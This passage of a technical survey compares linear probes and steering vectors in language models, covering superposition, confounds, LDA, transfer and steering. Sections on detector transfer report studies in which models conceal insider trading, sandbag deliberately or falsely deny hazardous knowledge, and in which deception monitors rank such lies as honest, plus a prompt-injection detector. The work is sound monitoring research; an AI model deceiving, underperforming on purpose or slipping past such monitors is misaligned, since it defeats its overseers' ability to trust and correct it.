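With balanced examples, Δ is exactly f_cat, so all of the 0.60 comes from interference. Confounding adds the other 0.25. LDA greatly reduces the effect of happiness in both columns because happiness varies within each class.

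### How many dimensions linear reading needs

How much superposition a linear score can tolerate depends mainly on k, the number of features active in one text. Garg and colleagues show that about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear readouts to recover all m features to within a tolerance ε, for every combination of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. At least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary. Both bounds hold up to constants that depend on ε.

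The k² comes from the worst case, in which k active features all interfere in the same direction. Their total then stays below ε only if each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps that small when d is about (log m)/(ε/k)², which equals k²(log m)/ε². The lower bound also covers reading vectors that differ from the feature directions. Its proof shows that with too few dimensions, some reading vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text that activates those k features pushes the total interference above ε.

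Sparse recovery, which searches for a small set of active features that explains the activation, needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions when the directions are suitable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with m = 1,000,000 concepts, of which k = 100 are active at once. Sparse recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions.

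These figures are only illustrative, because they come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. The lower bound for linear recovery also applies only when ε exceeds k^(3/2)√(5/m), which is 2.2 here. A tolerance that large is useless for strengths between −1 and 1, since estimating every strength as 0 would meet it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network with 4,096 dimensions is too small.

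Newer results relax the demand that every combination must work. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, takes one fixed set of k active features and random directions. Interference contributions then partly cancel, and their total grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

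For a million features, 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for the worst case would need 2.6 million dimensions at the same settings, more than one per feature.

Detecting one concept is easier still, because it requires only one of the million readings. For a single feature, the same inequality has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(2m/δ), so with 4,096 dimensions the chance of an error above 0.5 is less than 1.2%. If all the active strengths are 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16, which corresponds to a d′ of about 6. Ordinary superposition is therefore a minor problem for a single detector when the directions are random and the strengths are similar. One strong feature with a large overlap, like happiness in the cat example, can distort the reading more than a hundred random ones.

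### Correlated features

Real feature directions are unlikely to be random. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia passages to study how correlations shape these directions (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*). Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network was trained to compress this list into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it.

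The networks often gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. "December" overlapped with "Christmas", so its presence helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, like the circles found in language models. "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it was the only input word, but in 81% of the real passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues call this effect constructive interference.

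Penalising large weights during training made correlated features more likely to share directions. If features have nearly separate directions, each needs a direction of length about 1, so the total squared weight is about the number of features. Sharing directions can reduce it to about the number of dimensions. Both arrangements appeared in a single network with 800 dimensions, where a linear readout explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout.

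These networks are much simpler than language models, but the results suggest that confounding and interference often reinforce each other. Texts about Christmas mention December more than other texts do, so December enters Δ as a confound. If the network has also learned overlapping directions for the two, December raises the Christmas score even when the examples are balanced. This can help detection, since December is real evidence of Christmas. In steering, adding the correct direction for Christmas may still push the model towards December, because balancing the data removes the confound but not the overlap.

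### Using other concepts to filter the mean difference

Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), the projection method by Xenos and colleagues described earlier, tries to remove confounds by using examples of other concepts. Let μ_t be the mean activation for the target concept and μ_G the average of all the class means. For each class c, S_c is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ. It therefore includes both the variation within the class and the distance of its mean from μ_G. CCS chooses k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U, to maximise

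tr(Uᵀ(S_t − r S̄)U)

where S̄ is the average of S_c over the other classes and r sets how strongly to penalise their variation. The solution consists of the k eigenvectors of S_t − r S̄ with the largest eigenvalues. The steering vector is UUᵀ(μ_t − μ_G), the part of the centred mean that lies in the chosen directions.

LDA reduces any component that varies within the classes, whereas CCS compares a component's variation in the target class with its variation in the other classes. CCS can therefore keep a concept whose strength varies from text to text, the case in which LDA did worst above. But CCS doesn't remove a constant confound. If every target example has a certain layout and no other example does, the layout contributes to S_t in the same way as the concept.

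In the experiment described earlier, about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The centred mean scored 0.306 on AxBench without the projection and 0.543 with it. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction gave 0.583, so CCS achieved most of the same improvement without labels. The experiment doesn't test a constant confound, because the remaining 10% of examples came from other groups and topic still varied.

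In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks in all three models. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2, and scores on the other benchmarks range from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | No steering | Mean difference | Best of the other five | CCS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
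| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best on AxBench. In a blind study on ten AxBench concepts, 23 people ranked five of the conditions in the same order as the language model that scored them.

CCS has two settings to tune, k and r, that the mean difference doesn't have, but with both fixed it still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Applying its projection to the ordinary mean difference raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on centring. Using five to ten other concepts was enough to get most of the gain. Xenos and colleagues didn't compare CCS with LDA or ridge-regularized directions, so we don't know whether it is better than a ridge-regularized direction with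 a well-chosen λ.

### Matched pairs and balanced data

The most direct remedy is to make the two sets alike in everything except the concept. Unlike LDA, this removes constant confounds as well as variable ones, but only those the experimenter thinks of. For example, if all the texts with the concept are lists, we need to add texts with the concept that aren't lists, or add lists to the other set.

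Matched pairs balance many features at once, including ones nobody has named. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition, in which both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. The topic, length and wording of the question therefore cancel. Anything that always changes with the concept remains, so if the answer showing the behaviour were always option A, Δ would include the difference between the letters.

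Pairing positive and negative examples helps only if it changes which examples are used or how much weight each gets. Pairing existing texts one to one leaves Δ unchanged, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages. The nearest-neighbour pairing that Hiramatsu and colleagues use can change Δ, because several positive examples may share the same negative partner. This gives more weight to the negative examples that most resemble the positive ones. But the match is imperfect, and because it is based on the activations, it may also favour negative examples in which the concept is partly present.

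Many datasets don't contain paired examples. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts answers to the same question where the data include them. For film reviews labelled by sentiment, it uses an ordinary mean difference rather than writing artificial counterparts. For the answer-label confound, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests balancing the correct and incorrect sets by answer class, swapping the labels in the prompt template, or projecting out the directions that the model uses to output the labels. As in the cat example, projecting out a direction that overlaps with the concept also removes part of the concept.

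It is less clear how broad the comparison set should be. *Steering Without Breaking* reports that contrasting sports articles with business articles gave more specific features than contrasting them with all other topics. Under the additive model, the broader contrast should be more specific. If topics have perpendicular directions of equal length, sports minus business has a cosine of 0.71 with the sports direction, because it also includes the negative of the business direction. Sports minus the average of ten other topics has a cosine of 0.95. The narrower contrast might still work better in practice if the two sets of articles are more alike in style. CCS, however, improved when Xenos and colleagues added more comparison concepts.

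We can check a concept direction by estimating a second direction for a suspected confound, such as length or topic, and taking the cosine between the two. A high cosine could come from either confounded examples or overlapping features. To tell which, we can balance the examples on the suspected confound and estimate the concept direction again. In the cat example, balancing lowers the cosine between Δ and f_happy from 0.81 to 0.60. Confounding caused the drop, and the remaining 0.60 comes from overlap in the network, which no choice of examples will remove.

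## Which detectors survive a change of data

LDA gives the best linear score for texts that resemble the training examples. A detector in use will also meet texts from other sources, where the correlations that LDA relies on may be different. Write Δ′ for the difference between the class means on the new data and Σ′ for the within-class covariance there. (The prime marks new data, except in d′ itself.) A direction w estimated on the old data then has

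d′ = wᵀΔ′ / √(wᵀΣ′w)

The numerator changes if the concept moves activations differently in the new texts, and the denominator changes if the noise does.

### When the noise changes

In the earlier example with Δ = (2, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, LDA gives the direction (1, −0.8) and ridge with λ = τ gives (1, −0.4). Suppose only the correlation changes in the new data. The table gives d′, with AUROC in brackets.

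| New correlation | Mean difference | Ridge, λ = τ | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 2.00 (0.92) | 2.77 (0.98) | 3.33 (0.99) |
| 0.4 | 2.00 (0.92) | 2.18 (0.94) | 2.00 (0.92) |
| 0 | 2.00 (0.92) | 1.86 (0.91) | 1.56 (0.87) |
| −0.8 | 2.00 (0.92) | 1.49 (0.85) | 1.17 (0.80) |

In the last row, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of cancelling it. A direction (1, −c) gives scores a variance of 1 + c² − 2cρ′, where ρ′ is the new correlation. The mean difference gives a variance of 1, so the subtraction helps only if ρ′ is above c/2. LDA therefore beats the mean difference as long as the correlation stays above half its training value. Regularization protects against a change of data as well as sampling error, because ridge subtracts less and so beats the mean difference until the correlation falls to 0.2.

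The opposite can happen when the noise that the two coordinates share becomes stronger, perhaps because the new texts cover more topics. Suppose the variance along (1, 1) rises from 1.8 to 7.2 and everything else stays the same. The mean difference falls to a d′ of 1.04 and an AUROC of 0.77. LDA still cancels most of the shared noise, so its d′ is 2.92 and its AUROC is 0.98. If the concept's effect halves and the covariance doesn't change, every d′ halves and LDA keeps its advantage.

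A change in the noise alone can't make a working detector rank Gaussian classes the wrong way round, because it affects only the denominator. If AUROC on new data is well below 0.5, the numerator must have changed sign, so the class means have moved. Several experiments below report AUROCs this low.

### Tests of covariance adjustment on new datasets

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They wanted to detect malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that a language model reads during a task. For each attention head, they computed the share of attention that falls on the user's instruction rather than on this material, then fitted LDA to these shares under four assumptions about the covariance. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2 1.5B after training on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks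 on AI agents.

| Covariance | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Correlations within a layer only | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Variances only | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Identity (mean difference) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

On AgentDojo, both versions that use correlations did better than the two that ignore them. On the three new datasets, the diagonal rule, which uses only the variances, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the full covariance and 0.60 for the mean difference.

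Kawasaki and Lee conclude that correlations between heads are specific to the training data. However, their AgentDojo subset has only 51 examples for 336 heads, even counting the test examples, so the estimated correlations were very noisy. The experiment can't separate that noise from a real change in the correlations. It also covers only one model and uses attention shares rather than activations.

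*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) argues that LDA directions should transfer better because they allow for differences in length, wording and rhetorical style among harmful prompts. In its experiments, LDA beat the mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100), which is too little to settle whether LDA is better.

More studies compare the mean difference with logistic regression, which also takes correlations into account. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained both detectors on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on texts from other sources. With averaging over tokens, logistic regression recognised high-stakes conversations with an AUROC of 0.774, and the mean difference with 0.737. For sycophancy, the best detector was a mean difference at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879.

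For deception, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of estimator, and the type of deception mattered most. Over two new datasets combined, logistic regression scored 0.722 when averaged over tokens and 0.571 at the last token, where the mean difference scored 0.696. In one dataset, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the system prompt differed, and the mean difference reached 0.992. In the other, the answers themselves differed, and no detector scored above 0.706.

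*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested deception detectors on four kinds of lie absent from the training data. Averaged over the four kinds and two layers of a Mistral model, AUROC was 0.47 for logistic regression and 0.41 for the mean difference. New detectors trained within each test set averaged 0.93, though they used activations from a follow-up question instead of the answer. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, both transferred detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.19. Scores that low mean the detectors usually ranked these lies as more honest than the true answers, and no adjustment for noise would explain that.

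### How far the concept's direction moves

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much the mean difference changes between datasets. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers. Within a dataset, adjusting for covariance helped a great deal, provided that the adjustment was regularized:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
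|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.790 |

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best detector. Whitening the activations first hurts performance because it amplifies directions in which they hardly vary, and the estimates in those directions are mostly noise.

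The title's claim also rests partly on a drop in AUROC to 0.499 when the experimenters removed the mean difference from the activations. The erasure theorem predicts this drop for any concept, so the result isn't evidence that hallucination has an especially simple representation.

The mean differences from different datasets had an average cosine of only 0.12. The classes are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along each dataset's own mean difference. If the variance is similar along the other datasets' directions, a transferred mean difference has a d′ of roughly 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 and an AUROC of about 0.55. Lee, Seo and Lim adapted a logistic detector with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, but still reached an average of only 0.70 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.93 for detectors trained on the dataset itself. In a small test on a model's own answers, the mean difference from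 the prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477.

They suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. As evidence, they split one dataset into halves by question category and found that the two mean differences had a cosine of 0.85. But the halves also share a format and a labelling method, so the mean differences would agree just as well if they reflected those rather than the kind of hallucination.

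One direction can work across many datasets even when training on any single dataset fails to find it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B and chose logistic regression for its transfer between types of truth. Detectors trained on one of five types, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, generalised well to the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on an "expectation-inverted" set, in which the prompt asks for dishonest statements. A detector trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types. A detector trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

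Variance is a poor guide to finding a direction that still works on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception detector on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two harder datasets, where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms. AUROC was 0.706 and 0.606. When they retrained the detector on the same role-playing texts using only 13 or 14 principal components, chosen with labels from the new datasets, AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. Using the same number of components with the greatest variance gave far worse results. Ridge and LDA weight each component by its variance and its class difference in the training data, and neither quantity indicates whether that difference will recur in other data.

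Yoo and Skapars also found a partial substitute for the labels. They had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply to other kinds of deception. The 19 components the model rated highest gave 0.881 and 0.662.

### Comparing two detectors by their scores

The ordinary cosine between two detectors is a poor predictor of transfer, because it counts directions in which activations hardly vary as much as any others. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use instead

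MCS(w, v) = wᵀMv / ( √(wᵀMw) √(vᵀMv) )

where w is the old detector, v is a detector trained on the new data, and M is the covariance of all the new examples together. This is simply the correlation between the two detectors' scores on the new texts.

Across pairs of truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, MCS predicted the AUROC of w on the new data almost linearly, with an R² of 0.98. Across other layers, models and concepts, R² was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the ordinary cosine, it was between 0.06 and 0.72.

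The proof assumes classes of equal size, Gaussian scores within each class, and the LDA direction of the new data as v. Let z be the d′ of v on the new data. Since M = Σ′ + ¼Δ′Δ′ᵀ and v = Σ′⁻¹Δ′, multiplying out gives

MCS = (d′/z) √( (1 + z²/4) / (1 + d′²/4) )

which approaches d′/√(4 + d′²) as z grows. AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). Both rise steeply at first and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS. For example, a d′ of 1 gives an MCS of 0.45, for which the line predicts an AUROC of 0.75, and the true value is 0.76. The line fails near an MCS of 1, where it would predict an AUROC above 1.

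With classes of equal size, d′/√(4 + d′²) is also the correlation between a detector's score and the label. If v separates the new classes almost perfectly, its score nearly matches the label, so MCS measures how closely w's score follows the label. This makes the strong relation between MCS and AUROC less surprising. MCS is more useful for explaining why two detectors with a low ordinary cosine can detect the same concept than for predicting performance. It can't be used to predict performance on unlabelled data because computing v requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure AUROC directly.

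The relation weakens when the assumptions fail. R² fell to 0.83 when the within-class covariance replaced M, and to 0.79 when the mean difference was used as v. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 with unbalanced classes and to 0.67 with classes close together.

### New combinations of features

A detector can also fail when every feature is familiar and keeps its direction but the features appear in new combinations, like those in the synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

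The earlier directions were (1, 0) for cat, (0.6, 0.8) for happy, and (−0.6, 0.8) for question. The training texts are happy statements about cats, with activation (1.6, 0.8), and happy questions about other things, with activation (0, 1.6). The mean difference is (1.6, −0.8), which equals f_cat − f_question. It separates the training texts perfectly, and LDA gives the same direction if the noise is equal in all directions.

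If we add a question about a cat that isn't happy, its activation is (0.4, 0.8) and its score is 0, because the two features' contributions cancel. A happy statement about something else has activation (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.32, so the detector ranks the text without a cat above the text with one.

More training data would remove the confound between cats and questions, but the linear detector would still fail. The happy statement's activation, (0.6, 0.8), lies on the line segment between (0.4, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8), the activations of two texts about cats. Any linear score for the happy statement therefore falls between theirs, so no direction can rank both cat texts above it. This happens because three features share two dimensions. In larger spaces, such overlap usually does little harm, and the main danger is a combination of features that was missing from the training data.

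### Thresholds

A detector can keep its AUROC and still make many more errors, because a shift shared by all the new activations leaves the old threshold in the wrong place.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for detectors of harmful requests, a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the detectors flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

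Moving the threshold isn't always enough. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. A harmful request can score above its harmless partner even though the two classes' scores overlap across topics, so any threshold that catches most harmful requests also blocks many harmless ones. Here topic adds to the score variance wᵀΣ′w, and LDA doesn't learn to cancel that contribution when the training texts vary little in topic.

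### Which data to estimate from

The choice of data often matters more than the choice of detector. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several types of detector on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The standard deviation of accuracy across test datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. The differences between types of detector were small compared with this variation across datasets. For deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of training prompt. Its best universal detector improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best detector for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108.

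If labelled examples come from several sources, we can compute Δ and Σ within each source and average them. Averaging keeps correlations that persist across sources and cancels those that change sign. *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026) develops a related idea for medical data. It splits each source's mean difference into a shared part and a random deviation, and derives how much weight to give the others when classifying examples from one source.

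Unlabelled texts from the new source can help too. If the concept still has the same effect, so that Δ′ = Δ, the covariance of all the new texts together gives the same LDA direction as Σ′. Multiplying the old Δ by the inverse of this covariance gives the best direction for the new data. In the example with the correlation reversed, this recovers (1, 0.8) and a d′ of 3.33 without new labels. But if Δ′ points in a different direction from Δ, the adjustment partly cancels the signal we want, because the new covariance includes the concept's own variation along Δ′.

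To find out which case applies, we can split the change in d′ into two factors:

d′(new) / d′(old) = (wᵀΔ′ / wᵀΔ) × √(wᵀΣw / wᵀΣ′w)

The first factor is the share of the class difference that remains, and the second is the effect of the change in noise. A useful experiment would hold out one dataset at a time, keep the layer, tokens and Δ̂ fixed, and vary only the covariance. It would compare the identity, the variances alone, and a range of λ with Σ̂ estimated from one source, several sources, or unlabelled texts in the held-out set. If the change in noise makes LDA do worse than the mean difference, a covariance from better-matched texts should restore its advantage. If the remaining share of the class difference is near zero or negative for every choice of covariance, the detector needs new labelled examples.

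## Does the best detector also steer best?

In most tests, the best detector was not the best steering vector. Several groups have compared the two by using the same directions for both jobs, or by scoring detectors on how well they change a model's behaviour. The arguments for Δ and for LDA suggest steering with the mean difference and detecting with a covariance-adjusted direction, but in these tests the best steering vector was often not Δ. Which direction steered best depended on the concept, the layer and the steering method.

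### CausalGym

An early comparison came from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. It covers 29 tasks on English grammar and nine Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task pairs "The author near the senators", which the model should continue with "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The experimenters estimated a direction for singular against plural and swapped that one component between the two sentences. If a is a vector of length 1, h_b the activation for the sentence being processed and h_s the activation for its partner, the swap replaces h_b with

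h_b + (aᵀh_s − aᵀh_b) a

The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap raises the odds of the partner's continuation, so a score of 2.91 means the odds rise about 18-fold. The last column shows this score minus the score on a control task whose two continuations are the arbitrary words "dog" and "give".

| Direction | 14M | 410M | 6.9B | 6.9B minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the swap (DAS) | 3.94 | 10.24 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
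| Logistic regression | 1.16 | 3.69 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 0.48 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds its direction by gradient descent on the model's output after the swap. It has by far the largest effect, but it can also make the model produce "dog" and "give". When this is counted against it, DAS no longer ranks first in the largest model. LDA is barely better than a random direction at every model size.

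The swap is a harsh test for LDA because it uses the direction a twice, first to measure how far apart the two sentences are and then to push along. Averaged over pairs that differ in the concept, the push is (aᵀΔ)a. Its component along Δ is cos²θ times the length of Δ, where θ is the angle between a and Δ. If only this component affected the output, a cosine of 0.3 would leave 9% of the mean difference's effect, which is about what LDA achieves in the largest model. The swap also fixes the size of the push, so the experimenter can't compensate for a small cosine by pushing harder.

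Too few examples may also have hurt LDA, whose formula in the paper includes no regularization. But this can't easily explain LDA's results on the two smallest models, which have 128 and 256 dimensions, because each task had 400 training examples.

Logistic regression did slightly better than the mean difference at every size, which seems to contradict the case for Δ. The experiments used to tune its ridge penalty suggest an explanation:

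| Model | No penalty | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 31M | 1.77 | 2.03 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 70M | 1.72 | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.12 |

Without a penalty, logistic regression scores below the mean difference in all three models. As the penalty grows, the score rises above the mean difference's and then falls back towards it, as expected if a very strong penalty turns the weights towards Δ. The probe scores come from a tuning set and the mean-difference scores from the test set, so small gaps between them mean little. Arora and colleagues leave the benefit of the penalty as an open question. An L1 penalty, by contrast, cut the score to less than half that of an unpenalized probe even at its best setting, so these directions were not sparse in the network's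 own coordinates.

### AxBench

Swapping a grammatical feature between two nearly identical sentences is much easier than changing what a chatbot writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on open-ended concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For detection, each text received the highest score of any of its tokens. For steering, a language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean, so a reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with any rating of 0 gets 0.

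The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and the mean difference was well behind both. SAEs did worse than the mean difference at both tasks. In Sadeghi and Becker's summary, linear probes detected about as well as the mean difference but had different effects when used to steer.

The benchmark also includes ReFT-r1, a method that trains a single vector for both detection and steering. During training, the highest detection scores in a text determine how far the vector pushes the activations, and the model is rewarded for producing text that contains the concept. ReFT-r1 was competitive at detection and the only steering method of its kind to compete with prompting and fine-tuning. So at least one method finds directions that both detect and steer fairly well, although it needs more than the means and covariance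 of labelled activations.

The training data may have lowered the mean difference's steering scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote those without it, so Δ includes the difference in authorship as well as the concept. The detection test partly controls for this, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote its hardest negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. The steering test has no such control, and a vector that also pushes Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style could lose points for fluency or relevance.

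Later work has changed the ranking. The covariance filter of Xenos and colleagues raised steering scores on AxBench by 75% to 151% over the mean difference, depending on the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAEs come close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, when labelled data are used to select and describe the units. SAEs therefore did poorly in the original benchmark partly because the right units were not selected.

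### Detection and steering along one family

Both benchmarks compare only a few fixed directions, so they can't show which direction between LDA and the mean difference is best. Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions (13 regularized discriminants w_λ and the mean difference Δ), each for both detection and steering. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle.

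The truthfulness experiment used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The model was given the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

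They compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They set this level to the side effect of Δ at a fixed strength, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. This let them push harder along directions that disturb the model less.

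A short derivation shows why detection and steering can favour different directions under this rule. As before, a small push a·v changes the behaviour by about a·gᵀv, where g is the behaviour's gradient. The KL divergence grows with the square of the push, as ½a²vᵀBv, where the matrix B records how sensitive the predictions on neutral text are to pushes in each direction. At a fixed side effect, the steering effect is then proportional to

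gᵀv / √(vᵀBv)

This has the same form as d′ = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀΣw). By the argument that gave the LDA direction, the best detector is Σ⁻¹Δ and the best steering vector is B⁻¹g, if both matrices are invertible. We can estimate Δ and Σ from labelled activations, but g and B depend on what the later layers do.

The two sets of quantities could still be related. If B is proportional to Σ⁻¹, steering vectors with equal side effects have equal Mahalanobis size. If the model's later layers also read the concept with the LDA direction, Δ is the best steering vector. Quemy's results for GPT-2 small are roughly consistent with B being proportional to Σ⁻¹. But neither condition is guaranteed, so the best steering vector has to be found by experiment.

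The table shows the values of λ that worked best. A range covers all the directions within one standard error of the best one.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Detection best at | Steering best at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ |
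| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ |

In all six cases, the best steering directions lay closer to Δ than the best detectors did, and the ranges never overlapped. Δ had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered 21% to 64% as strongly as Δ, and no direction was clearly better than Δ. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δ, and an intermediate direction did better than both.

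### Predicting the steering curve

Much of this pattern follows from the assumption that Sadeghi and Becker tested in Gemma, that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along Δ. Write S(λ) for the steering effect of w_λ and a_λ for the strength at which it reaches the side-effect limit, with S(Δ) and a_Δ for the mean difference. Then

S(λ) / S(Δ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δ) × cos(w_λ, Δ)

At λ = τ, the cosine with Δ is between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for Δ. The extra strength doesn't make up for the loss of alignment, so the good detectors steer weakly. Directions further along the family can steer better than Δ. For example, one with a cosine of 0.9 that can be pushed 1.3 times as strongly should steer 17% better, because it leaves out a part of Δ that mostly caused side effects.

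The predicted curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones over the 14 directions. The prediction uses the measured side effects and the effect of Δ, so it tests little besides the assumption about alignment.

For sentiment at 100τ, the formula predicts 1.12 times the effect of Δ in LLaMA and 1.19 times in Qwen, but the measured values were 1.29 and 1.51. Something perpendicular to Δ must also have steered the models towards positive words. In Gemma, the prediction is too low for both concepts because its Δ seems to contain a large inactive component.

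### Sentiment and matched texts

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the gain from intermediate directions was real by choosing the best λ on one set of held-out prompts and measuring its effect on another. For sentiment, the chosen direction steered 27% to 56% better than Δ. For truthfulness, the largest gain was just under the 10% minimum they had set in advance.

However, detection and steering had not used quite the same texts. For sentiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt included an instruction that the detection texts lacked. A repeat of the experiment therefore used matching texts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of Δ.

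| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original | λ = τ, matched | Chosen λ, original | Chosen λ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

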